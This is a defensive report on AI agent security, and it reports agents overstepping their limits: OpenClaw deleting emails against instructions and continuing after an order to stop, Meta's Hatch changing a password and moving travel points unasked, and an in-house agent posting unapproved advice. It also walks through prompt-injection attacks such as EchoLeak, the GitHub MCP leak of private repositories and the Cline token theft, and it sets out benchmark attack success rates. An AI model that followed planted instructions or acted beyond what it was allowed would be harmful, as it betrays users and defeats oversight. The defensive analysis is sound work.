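The unsafe line pastes the city into a string of Python code and runs it, so any Python in the city value becomes part of the program. The safe line compares two values and never treats the city as code.

The framework's developers had anticipated the danger. Their check accepted only one kind of Python expression, rejected any that contained a name on a blocklist of dangerous names, and ran the rest with Python's built-in functions removed. The researchers got past all three barriers. Python has many ways to reach the same function, and the blocklist did not cover them all.

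The repair relies mainly on *allow-lists*, which permit only what they name. The framework now accepts only a few harmless kinds of expression, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and only approved function calls. The expression may refer only to the record. Attacks that nobody foresaw, which the old check let through, now fail by default.

The CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10 and lists version 1.39.4 as the fix. The score does not measure how many programs were exposed. An attacker needed a way to influence the input of an agent that used one particular in-memory store with its default settings. The record recommends against using that store in live products. A day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation.

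The other flaw, in the version of Semantic Kernel for Microsoft's .NET platform, let code escape from an otherwise sound *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files. Agents could run Python in this sandbox, which was on a separate cloud machine. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to the computer where the agent ran. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on that computer to save a file. Code that was harmless inside the sandbox could therefore be copied to the agent's computer and later run there.

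Microsoft removed the mark, so the model can no longer call the function. It also added a check that files go only into permitted folders when programmers call the function from their own code. Similar functions that could copy files from the computer into the sandbox exposed private files in the same way. Developers have to switch on the new protections for those functions.

Updating the framework fixes both vulnerabilities but does not show whether anyone exploited them earlier. Microsoft advises teams to look for signs of exploitation on the machine, such as an agent that suddenly started command lines, during the period when a vulnerable version was installed.

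Developers of newer frameworks are still making the original mistake. *CVE-2026-61447* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers PraisonAI, an agent framework that ran model-written Python with no check or sandbox until version 1.6.78. The vulnerability has a severity score of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-37003* (2026), published in August, reports that Agno passed arguments from the model directly to Python and the shell in versions up to 2.5.8.

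### Password resets for strangers

An ordinary function can do as much harm as an interpreter if it skips a check that its callers used to make. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (June 2026) reported that Meta's support assistant had given hackers access to other people's accounts because they asked for it. Their only preparation was to use a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region.

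In its breach notice, Meta blamed a bug in separate code: the system did not verify that the email address supplied with a password-reset request matched the one on the account. Meta's statement that the tool itself had worked properly is generous, but its diagnosis points to the right repair. Comparing two email addresses takes one line of ordinary code and gives the same result every time. If the reset function makes that comparison, it will reject a mismatched address even when a customer has persuaded the assistant to request the reset.

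### Agents that acted without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted her emails despite clear instructions not to, and had carried on when she told it to stop, according to The Decoder. No attacker was involved. The instruction not to delete emails existed only as text in the model's input, and apparently so did the order to stop. A reliable stop button has to end the program's loop, so that no further tool call can run, whatever the model returns. The software could also have denied the agent permission to delete emails, or moved deleted emails to a folder from which she could restore them.

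A month later, an agent at Meta caused a security alert. In *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann reports that a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question. The agent posted a reply without approval, and its advice was wrong. As a result, unauthorized employees could see sensitive company and user data. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Meta confirmed the incident but denied that anyone had mishandled user data.

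Requiring confirmation before the agent posted would have given the engineer a chance to read the advice first, although the engineer might not have spotted the error. The post was labeled as AI-generated, but the label evidently did not prevent the exposure. The Decoder also reports that code changes by agents contributed to a 13-hour outage of a tool at Amazon Web Services in December 2025.

The fullest list of such mistakes comes from Meta's tests of a personal agent that its staff called Hatch. *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes Mann's reporting for The Information. Hatch changed the password on an employee's health-tracking account without asking, and sent an email that it had been told to clear with the user first. When one tester wanted a hotel booking, Hatch instead moved their travel points from Chase, a bank, to an account with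 the hotel company Hyatt. It also steered someone to a scam site.

A person familiar with the work told The Information that all these incidents came before Meta added its current safety layer. Hatch now stops at a "hard gate" and waits for the user's approval before it sends mail, opens a browser or connects to a network. The incidents explain why Meta wanted the gate, but they aren't evidence of how well it works. Meta released the agent as Muse on September 8, 2026. Paul (2026), in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, reports that it did so despite internal concerns about how the agent handles its access.

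Before the email gate was added, "ask me first" was an instruction to the model, which Weng and colleagues call a prompt-only rule, and Hatch broke it. With the gate, ordinary code holds the email until someone approves it. Semantic Kernel's fix went further by removing the model's access to the file-copying function, which makes the rule capability-bound.

### Isolating the code

A program that has to run model-written code can run it where there is little to steal or break. Auto-GPT ran model-written Python in a *container*, a walled-off environment with its own files. Liu and colleagues found two paths to code execution in Auto-GPT but counted neither as a vulnerability, because the container kept the code away from the host machine. However, other researchers had earlier found that code could escape from Auto-GPT's container by overwriting the file that configured it.

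The two applications that were protected against Liu and colleagues' attacks ran the Python in the user's own browser. An attacker who tricks such a program controls only a page on their own computer. This removes the risk to the server, but the browser has to download a Python interpreter on first use, and many add-on libraries do not work there. Containers also slowed Auto-GPT noticeably. A delay of a few seconds would be acceptable for the shop's product questions.

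A sandbox should also limit outside connections. All 16 applications where Liu and colleagues could run code had access to outside machines, which made lasting remote control possible. Code that can only read a copy of the product list and send back an answer gives an attacker much less. The sandbox should contain no passwords or keys, because code inside it can read them.

### Narrow queries and narrow rights

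Programmers solved the old SQL problem with *parameterized queries*, which keep the command apart from the data:

```
query = "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?"
result = database.run(query, [reply.order_number])
```

The database receives the query and the order number separately and treats the number as a value, whatever text it contains. The model can still return the wrong order number, but it can't turn the lookup into a deletion.

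This protection works only when the programmer writes the query. In a library such as Vanna.AI, the model writes the whole query, so the untrusted text is the command itself. The remaining control is to limit the permissions of the account that runs the query. If the account can only read the product table, a query that tries to delete orders will fail with an error. Read-only access alone is not enough, because a query can still show one customer another customer's orders. The shop could give the account a view of the database that contains only the current customer's rows.

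The same principle applies to the operating system. Liu and colleagues gained administrator rights on four of the servers they took over, without any complex attack. Two of the applications were already running as administrator. On the other two servers, badly set file permissions let the researchers give themselves those rights.

### A gate in front of every tool

An agent's program can put several of these checks in one place, between the model's request and the tool:

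```
 1  function run_tool(name, arguments, user):
 2      if name not in allowed_tools: return "not allowed"
 3      tool = allowed_tools[name]
 4      problem = tool.check(arguments, user)
 5      if problem: return problem
 6      if not tool.can_undo:
 7          if not ask_person(user, name, arguments):
 8              return "declined"
 9      log(user, name, arguments)
10      return tool.run(arguments)
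```

Line 2 would have blocked Semantic Kernel's file-copying function, unless someone had also added it to the list by mistake. In a password reset, line 4 compares the two email addresses. For that step, Microsoft advises treating every argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

Line 6 depends on how the tools work, so a programmer can reduce the number of confirmations by making more actions reversible. The program can move a deleted email to a folder for 30 days. The shop can hold each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel a bad one. Sending an email is reversible only if the program delays it, and a transfer of travel points may be impossible to reverse. A backup makes deletion reversible only if the agent's own account cannot delete the backup.

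### Approval by habit

A confirmation step protects the user only if the user reads the request. How much this matters is easy to work out with invented figures. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day. The user reads one request in five, approves the others by habit, and recognizes a harmful request nine times out of ten when reading it. The gate then stops

0.2 × 0.9 = 18%

of the harmful requests. If the agent asked only about the six steps a day that it could not undo, and the user read them all, the gate would stop 90% of the harmful requests among those six. It would stop none of the others, so the program has to make sure that those really are reversible.

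Meta's gate for Hatch covers opening a browser and connecting to a network, which a personal agent may do many times in an hour. It catches more kinds of mistake than a gate on email alone, but the more frequent approval requests also make people more likely to stop reading them.

A confirmation box that reads only "Send email?" gives the user almost no information. The program should show the recipient and the full text, taken from the arguments that the tool will receive, because a summary written by the model may leave out the part that is wrong.

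### Loops that run up a bill

An agent can also cause a loss through harmless steps if it repeats them without end, as some of the agent teams in the study by Rehman and colleagues did. The bill grows faster than the number of steps, because many agents send the whole history of the task with every model call. If each step adds k tokens to the history, the input for n steps comes to

k × n(n + 1) / 2

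If each step adds 2,000 tokens, 50 steps use about 2.6 million input tokens and 500 steps use about 250 million. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 50 steps cost about $13 and 500 steps cost about $1,250, nearly 100 times as much. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers both figures, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

The remedy is for ordinary code to limit the agent's steps and spending, because a model stuck in a loop may not recognize that it is looping. When the agent reaches the limit, the program should stop and hand the task to a person, along with a log of the agent's actions. Restarting automatically would only begin the loop again with a new budget.

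## How did text returned by tools come to act as instructions?

An agent sends its whole history with every model call, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of every tool result. That text may come from a web page, an email, a support ticket or a file, and often a stranger wrote it. If it changes the model's next tool call, the program carries out the stranger's wishes with the operator's permissions. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker needs no access to the program and only has to leave text where the program will read it.

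### From a web page to a refund

Suppose the shop replaces its refund function with an agent that can look up orders, open web pages and pay refunds. The simplest version is a short loop:

```
1  function handle_email(email):
2      history = shop_instructions + email.text
3      repeat up to 20 times:
4          reply = call_model("shop-model", history)
5          if reply has no tool call: return reply.text
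6          result = tools[reply.tool](reply.arguments)
7          history = history + reply + result
```

A customer writes that one mug from a $40 set arrived broken, asks for $12 back and links to a damage report on a website. The agent might handle the email like this:

| Pass through the loop | Tool call | Text that line 7 adds | Who wrote the tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Items, prices and payments | The shop |
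| 2 | Open the linked page | The damage report | Whoever controls the website |
| 3 | Pay a refund | A payment confirmation | The payment system |

The agent pays $12 if the page contains only a damage report, but it may pay $40 if someone has planted instructions in the page. Line 6 runs the call in both cases. The model's reply contains a tool name and arguments but no record of which text led to them, so the program cannot distinguish a customer's request from a model's mistake or a stranger's instruction.

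Loop & Retry's *How indirect prompt injection actually happens* (2026), a blog post about a similar support agent, divides the attack into placement, retrieval, interpretation and execution. In the shop's program, retrieval and execution both happen on line 6, which a programmer can inspect. Interpretation happens inside the model called on line 4, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

The domain validator described earlier would allow the $40, because the customer did pay that much, but it would stop anything larger. Text is harder to limit. If the agent can also send emails, a planted instruction could lead it to send one customer's address to another, and the validator would have no amount to check.

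### Labels in the prompt

Providers let programs send the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the tool results in separate, labelled parts. Software then joins the parts and their labels into a single sequence of tokens. Training can teach a model to give less weight to commands labelled as tool results. But the model still uses the whole sequence to calculate the next token, so the label doesn't guarantee that it will ignore those commands.

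A model can't ignore every request in the text it fetches, either. The shop's agent is meant to act on requests in emails. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, which developers add to a project to give agents instructions. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes agents running malware because of such a file. Labelling the file as data would defeat its purpose. The agent's program would need to determine whether the file's author can be trusted, which it can't do from the text alone.

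The problem is hard to test for because replies vary from run to run. Suppose a planted page changes the tool call in 1% of readings. A developer who tries the page 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99²⁰). If the agent reads the page 500 times in live use, the chance of at least one wrong call is above 99%.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and named it after SQL injection. Both problems come from mixing trusted and untrusted text in one string. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C of the NCSC argued that the comparison had become dangerous because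 it leads programmers to expect a similar fix.

Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately. The database parses the command before it uses the values, so the values can't change what the command means.

A language model processes instructions and data together, without first settling what the instructions mean. As David C puts it, there is only ever the "next token". The last sentence of a web page enters the same calculation as the shop's first instruction, and either can affect what the model writes next. Many programmers already send the page in a separate field, but the provider still has to put it into the token sequence for the model to use it.

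Older defences against SQL injection do not carry over well either. *Escaping*, for example, neutralizes the few characters that have a special meaning in SQL, such as the quotation mark that ends a piece of text. That works because the grammar of SQL lists those characters. English has no comparable list, and a filter that blocks known malicious phrases will miss the same request worded differently.

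David C suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The shop's agent, for example, can pay refunds, which the customer cannot do. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is handling, but a model has no dependable way to make that check. David C therefore advises limiting what an attacker could achieve by controlling the model. He cites a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under that rule, the shop's agent would lose its refund tool as soon as it read the customer's email, before it opened any link.

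His claim that prompt injection may never have a complete fix is a judgement about current models, not a proof. A future design might keep instructions and data apart inside the model, but his historical warning does not depend on whether that happens. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after programmers had built many websites without protection. Better defaults eventually made the flaw rare. Companies are now adding language models to existing products in much the same way and do not yet have an equally reliable default.

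### The first academic account

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect attack to the research literature in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, who could mostly misuse only their own session. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that programs that search the web or read documents let outsiders reach other people's sessions.

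Researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search assistant, along with code-completion tools and applications they had built. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page a user had open. Text on that page could change the assistant's behaviour even if the user could not see the text.

Planted text could reach a model when a program fetched it from a website or code repository, when it arrived by email, or when a user unknowingly copied it from a web page. The possible harms included stolen data, fraud, misleading summaries and *worms*, where an email assistant reads a planted message and sends it on to other people's assistants. The demonstrations were individual examples, so they showed that such attacks could work but not how often they would succeed.

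Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text with running untrusted code. In the LangChain and Vanna.AI cases, a separate interpreter ran the harmful program. With indirect injection, the model in effect acts as the interpreter, and the agent's tools are the commands available to it. Removing the Python interpreter from an agent therefore doesn't solve the problem if the agent can still make payments, publish content or send messages.

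### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for whether an agent exposes its user to data theft. The agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Applied to a slightly larger version of the shop's agent, the test gives this result:

| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in strangers' text | Can send data out |
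|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | Only if orders include customers' notes | No |
| Read the shop's inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open a web page | No | Yes | Yes, because each request reaches someone else's server |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes |

The agent as a whole meets all three conditions even though no single tool does, so a security review that approves tools one at a time would miss the danger. The danger grew with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users connect tools from many makers to one agent. Each maker can secure its own tool, but only the user knows which tools are running together.

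Willison's list of 17 affected products shows how common the combination is. It runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025 and includes products from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. Researchers had reported most of the problems, and the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly. The usual fix blocked the channel for sending out stolen data but left the model able to follow a stranger's instructions.

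Willison's test covers only data theft. The $40 refund requires only a stranger's text and a tool that pays money, and no private data leaves the shop. An agent can therefore do harm without meeting all of Willison's conditions, so the shop also has to check what each tool could change, spend or delete.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's information. It can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Only people inside the organization can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, and Copilot searches those emails too.

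Ravia's team at the security firm Aim Security found that one email could make Copilot leak its user's data. The recipient did not have to open the email, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. It could then send information from the user's earlier chats and documents to an outside server without anyone clicking anything.

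Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, and rules that limited the links and images an answer could contain and the addresses the page could contact. The researchers found a gap in each of these protections. They also concluded that no Copilot administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

Ravia calls the underlying flaw a "scope violation": text from outside the organization caused the model to use data from inside it. An ordinary file system would refuse such a request because it checks the rights of whoever is asking. Copilot retrieved everything with the employee's rights, including the outsider's email, so the distinction between outside text and internal data was lost once both were in the same prompt.

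GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalogue, lists two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, because its analysts did not count any effect beyond the vulnerable component or any ability to alter data. Microsoft and the database's analysts both assumed an attacker needs no account and no action by the user.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had repaired it on its own servers by June 11, when it published the advisory (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia knew of no affected customer. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration on a live commercial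 product with no known victims, though outsiders largely depend on Microsoft for that conclusion because it runs the service.

### A public bug report and private code

GitHub's MCP server gives an agent tools for working with *repositories*, the folders where GitHub stores projects. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that began with one. The researchers created a test account with a public Pac-Man game and several private projects, and posted an issue with planted instructions on the game's repository. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues.

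The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and put some of what it found into a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code, on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Every tool worked as GitHub had designed it. The owner was allowed to read the private projects and write to the public one, and the agent had both permissions at the same time. By default, Claude's desktop application asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow". The researchers attacked only their own account and had a commercial interest in the result, because they sold a scanner for such flaws. However, their description is detailed enough for others to judge the design, and the weakness does not depend on Claude.

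Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix this with a patch to its server alone, and proposed a rule that limits each session to one repository. In simplified form:

```
1  function check_repository(session, repository):
2      if session.repository is nothing:
3          session.repository = repository
4      if repository != session.repository:
5          return "one repository per session"
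6      return nothing
```

In the test, reading the issue would have tied the session to the Pac-Man project, and line 5 would have blocked access to the private projects whatever calls the model made. The rule would make the agent less useful, because it could no longer copy a fix from one project to another.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and access keys, and blocking calls that contained them. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have let the researchers' pull request through, since a salary is neither a password nor an access key.

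In December, GitHub (2025) began cleaning fetched content by default and added an optional "lockdown mode". In public repositories, according to GitHub, an agent in this mode sees only issues and comments from people with permission to change the code. This would have hidden the planted issue, but it would also hide genuine bug reports from strangers, so the mode suits a developer working on their own code better than a project that wants an agent to answer the public.

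Lockdown mode later turned out to have a bug. The server stored the result of a permission check for one user and reused it for others, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*. A wrong result could let text from outsiders reach the model without cleaning. An expired login for the first user could also make the check fail for everyone until someone restarted the server. Programmers can find and fix ordinary caching mistakes like these in the usual way, but they can't do the same for a model's tendency to follow planted text.

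### An issue title in Cline's build

The clearest case of harm outside a test involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant. On December 21, 2025, its developers added an automated job that started Claude to give a first response whenever someone opened an issue on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger the job and that Claude could run shell commands in it. A stranger could therefore influence those commands through an issue's title.

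The triage job had few rights on GitHub. It could read the code, which was public, and write on issues. But it shared a cache of files with the nightly job that released new versions. The release job had the credentials for publishing Cline, so an attacker who controlled the triage job could reach them through the shared files. A review of the triage job's listed permissions would not have shown this route.

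The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act on the report until he published his findings on February 9. It then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that users install the program from. The page that Cline's developers used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

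On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. This version also installed OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Summer Yue's emails, on users' computers without asking. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, reports that the rest of the package matched the previous release. The version remained available for about eight hours. Cline replaced it with version 2.4.0, revoked the token and switched to a publishing method that ties each release to an identified GitHub job.

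The altered package had about 4,000 downloads, according to the security firm StepSecurity (The Hacker News, 2026). Fewer people were probably affected, because automated scanners also download packages. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security firm, considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Whoever held the token could have published a much more harmful package.

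Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that the person "reportedly" used prompt injection to obtain the credentials. This is the most likely explanation because, by Cline's account, the vulnerable job exposed the token the attacker later used. The harm also required a shared cache, an unanswered report and a mistake in replacing the token. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the release, even if the model still followed planted instructions.

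### Browser agents in the summer of 2026

An agent inside a web browser tends to meet all of Willison's conditions from the start. The user is logged in to email and other accounts, strangers write most of the pages, and opening any page sends a request to an outside server.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July. Manifold Security's attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could imitate the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. Manifold rated the flaw more serious for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the agent would then read the data silently.

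This attack used a forged click rather than planted text, but as in the refund example, the program treated a signal from an outsider as the user's wish. The remedy is much simpler here because browsers mark each click to show whether a script generated it, and an extension can check that mark with a line of ordinary code. The sentences in a prompt have no equivalent mark.

The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic through its bug bounty program. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that the vulnerable code had stayed the same through eight updates and was still in the version released on July 7. The attack is harder to carry out than EchoLeak because a malicious extension must already be on the victim's computer.

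At the Black Hat security conference in August, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on Claude and Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the attacked agents could steal information, take over accounts and, in some cases, give an attacker control of the user's device, all without the user clicking anything. OpenAI had already decided to shut Atlas down that month.

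Zenity's Stav Cohen advised users to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to remove any access it doesn't need, according to Notebookcheck. For example, users should not sign in to their main mailbox or GitHub account with an AI browser. The site also reports that Zenity defeated the mode in which Claude asks for permission before acting. That is more serious than users approving requests out of habit, because even an attentive user may not be able to rely on the request.

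These demonstrations came from companies that sell security products. They show what the tested versions allowed, but they are weak evidence of how often the same attack would succeed against ordinary users, because a research team can choose the page, the user's request and the number of attempts.

### Use by criminals

There is now evidence that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security vendor Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

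Zscaler sells protection against online attacks, so it has a reason to publicize new ones. Its finding is still stronger evidence of criminal interest than a conference demonstration, because people outside the research team created the pages. But the planted text is evidence only of an attempt. Nobody loses money unless an agent reads the page, follows the instruction and has access to funds.

Even a low success rate could make the attempt worthwhile. Suppose a million agents visit such pages, and one in 10,000 sends $100. The criminals would collect $10,000, and the hidden text would have cost almost nothing to write. At that rate, a developer who tested one agent 100 times would have a 99% chance of seeing no payment.

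Successful attacks may be hard to recognize. In the payment records, a payment that an agent made because of a hidden instruction looks like any other payment the user authorized. An investigator would need the text of the page as the agent read it and the agent's full history. The shop can keep that evidence by logging every tool result with its source and every tool call that followed. These logs also help it find the cause of mistakes that no attacker caused.

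## Which defences reduced successful prompt injection, and at what cost?

Strangers can write instructions into the emails and web pages an AI agent reads, and developers can only lower the chance that the agent follows them or limit the damage when it does. Developers have tried training models to ignore planted instructions, screening text and tool calls with a second model, and writing programs that restrict what an agent can do once it has read text from a stranger. Researchers have published far more about how often these defences stop an attack than about how much useful work they block.

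### Measuring an attack and a defence

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. An agent that refused every task would score 0%, so a fair test also counts how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

AgentDojo is the common benchmark for defences against prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. The agent operates in a simulated office suite, bank, travel booking system or team chat. Each security case pairs an ordinary task, such as summarizing unread emails for a team lead, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The benchmark now has more than 900 such pairs. The attacker's text appears where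 a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email.

AgentDojo scores each run with ordinary code, so no model has to judge the result. After the agent stops, the code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether an email was sent or money was moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. If the agent can't make a transfer even when its user asks for it, the failure of an attack requesting that transfer isn't evidence that the agent resisted the attack.

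A defence can also fail by making the agent ignore instructions it should follow. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, therefore includes longer tasks with helpful instructions from third parties. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to check whether a defence still lets the agent finish its work.

The 2024 AgentDojo paper describes the attacks and defences it tested as relatively simple. Any fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. Anthropic warns in its September 2026 system card (safety test report) for Claude Fable 5.1 that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have done much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

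Updating the test set can change a model's score. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark built from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. In July 2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Some requests in the September runs also went to an older model, but Anthropic found that this made little difference on this benchmark.

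### From one attempt to many

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 99% of prompt injection attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a better model lowers the success rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to about 10%, and an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to bring it back to 63%.

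An attacker can also spread the attempts across many targets, for example by sending one email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If 100 shops ran the same refund agent, sending one email to each would give the attacker the same 63% chance of fooling at least one.

Repeated attempts on one target are usually not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, success by then would have been almost certain. Some tasks probably gave the attacker an easy opening and others gave none. Testers therefore often report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of *scenarios* (test situations) in which at least one attempt did.

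### Training the model to resist

A model's developer can train it on tasks where the tool results contain planted instructions, and reward it for finishing the user's task without obeying those instructions. Customers get the benefit by switching to the better model, without changing the rest of their program.

The results on Gray Swan's benchmark have improved quickly. It contains 1,804 attacks that worked across several models, spread over 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports these success rates for the attacker:

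| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish them, and the safeguards running alongside each model may have differed. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts also varied with the type of work. It was 4.1% when the model controlled a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the category closest to the shop's agent.

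In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about one direct attack in 2,000 (0.05%) against Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results, the rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. A developer who read only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads other people's text. Both are rates per attempt in OpenAI's test environments and do not predict how often real customers will suffer a breach.

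Prompt injection succeeded more often in harder tests. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5. A stronger version succeeded in 19.47% of attempts, and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because Shade practised on the same scenarios it was later tested on. A real attacker rarely knows the target so well, and 200 attempts might attract attention. These are fair reasons to treat 19.47% as a stress test, but the 0.3% is also doubtful, because a criminal targeting one popular agent can build a copy and practise on it.

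Letting the model reason before it acts often makes it more resistant to prompt injection, but it uses more tokens and takes longer. When Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen, Shade attacks succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without. In coding, however, the stronger version of Shade succeeded slightly more often when Opus 5 reasoned (90.93%) than when it didn't (84.94%).

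Gray Swan's earlier comparisons of this kind mislabelled some runs as "without thinking". The testers had left the thinking option unset and were misled by a changed default, since the newest Claude models reason when the option is unset. Anthropic had published the mislabelled results in previous system cards.

Newer and cheaper models appear to be improving too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1's, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model meant for quick, repetitive work such as sorting the shop's email.

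Anthropic's injection results for Fable 5.1 count successful attacks but not completed tasks, so they don't show whether a more resistant model also ignores more of the instructions it should follow, such as those in a project's AGENTS.md file. A shop that changes models would have to measure that itself, using emails that contain legitimate requests.

### Screening text and tool calls

Another approach puts a classifier between the agent and the outside world. The classifier can check each tool result for planted instructions before the agent's model reads it, or check each tool call before the program runs it. Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, does both. Its *probes* inspect incoming tool results and a second classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. StepGuard is a guard model that checks tool calls before they run. Its creators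 test it on AgentDojo, measuring both attack success and completed tasks.

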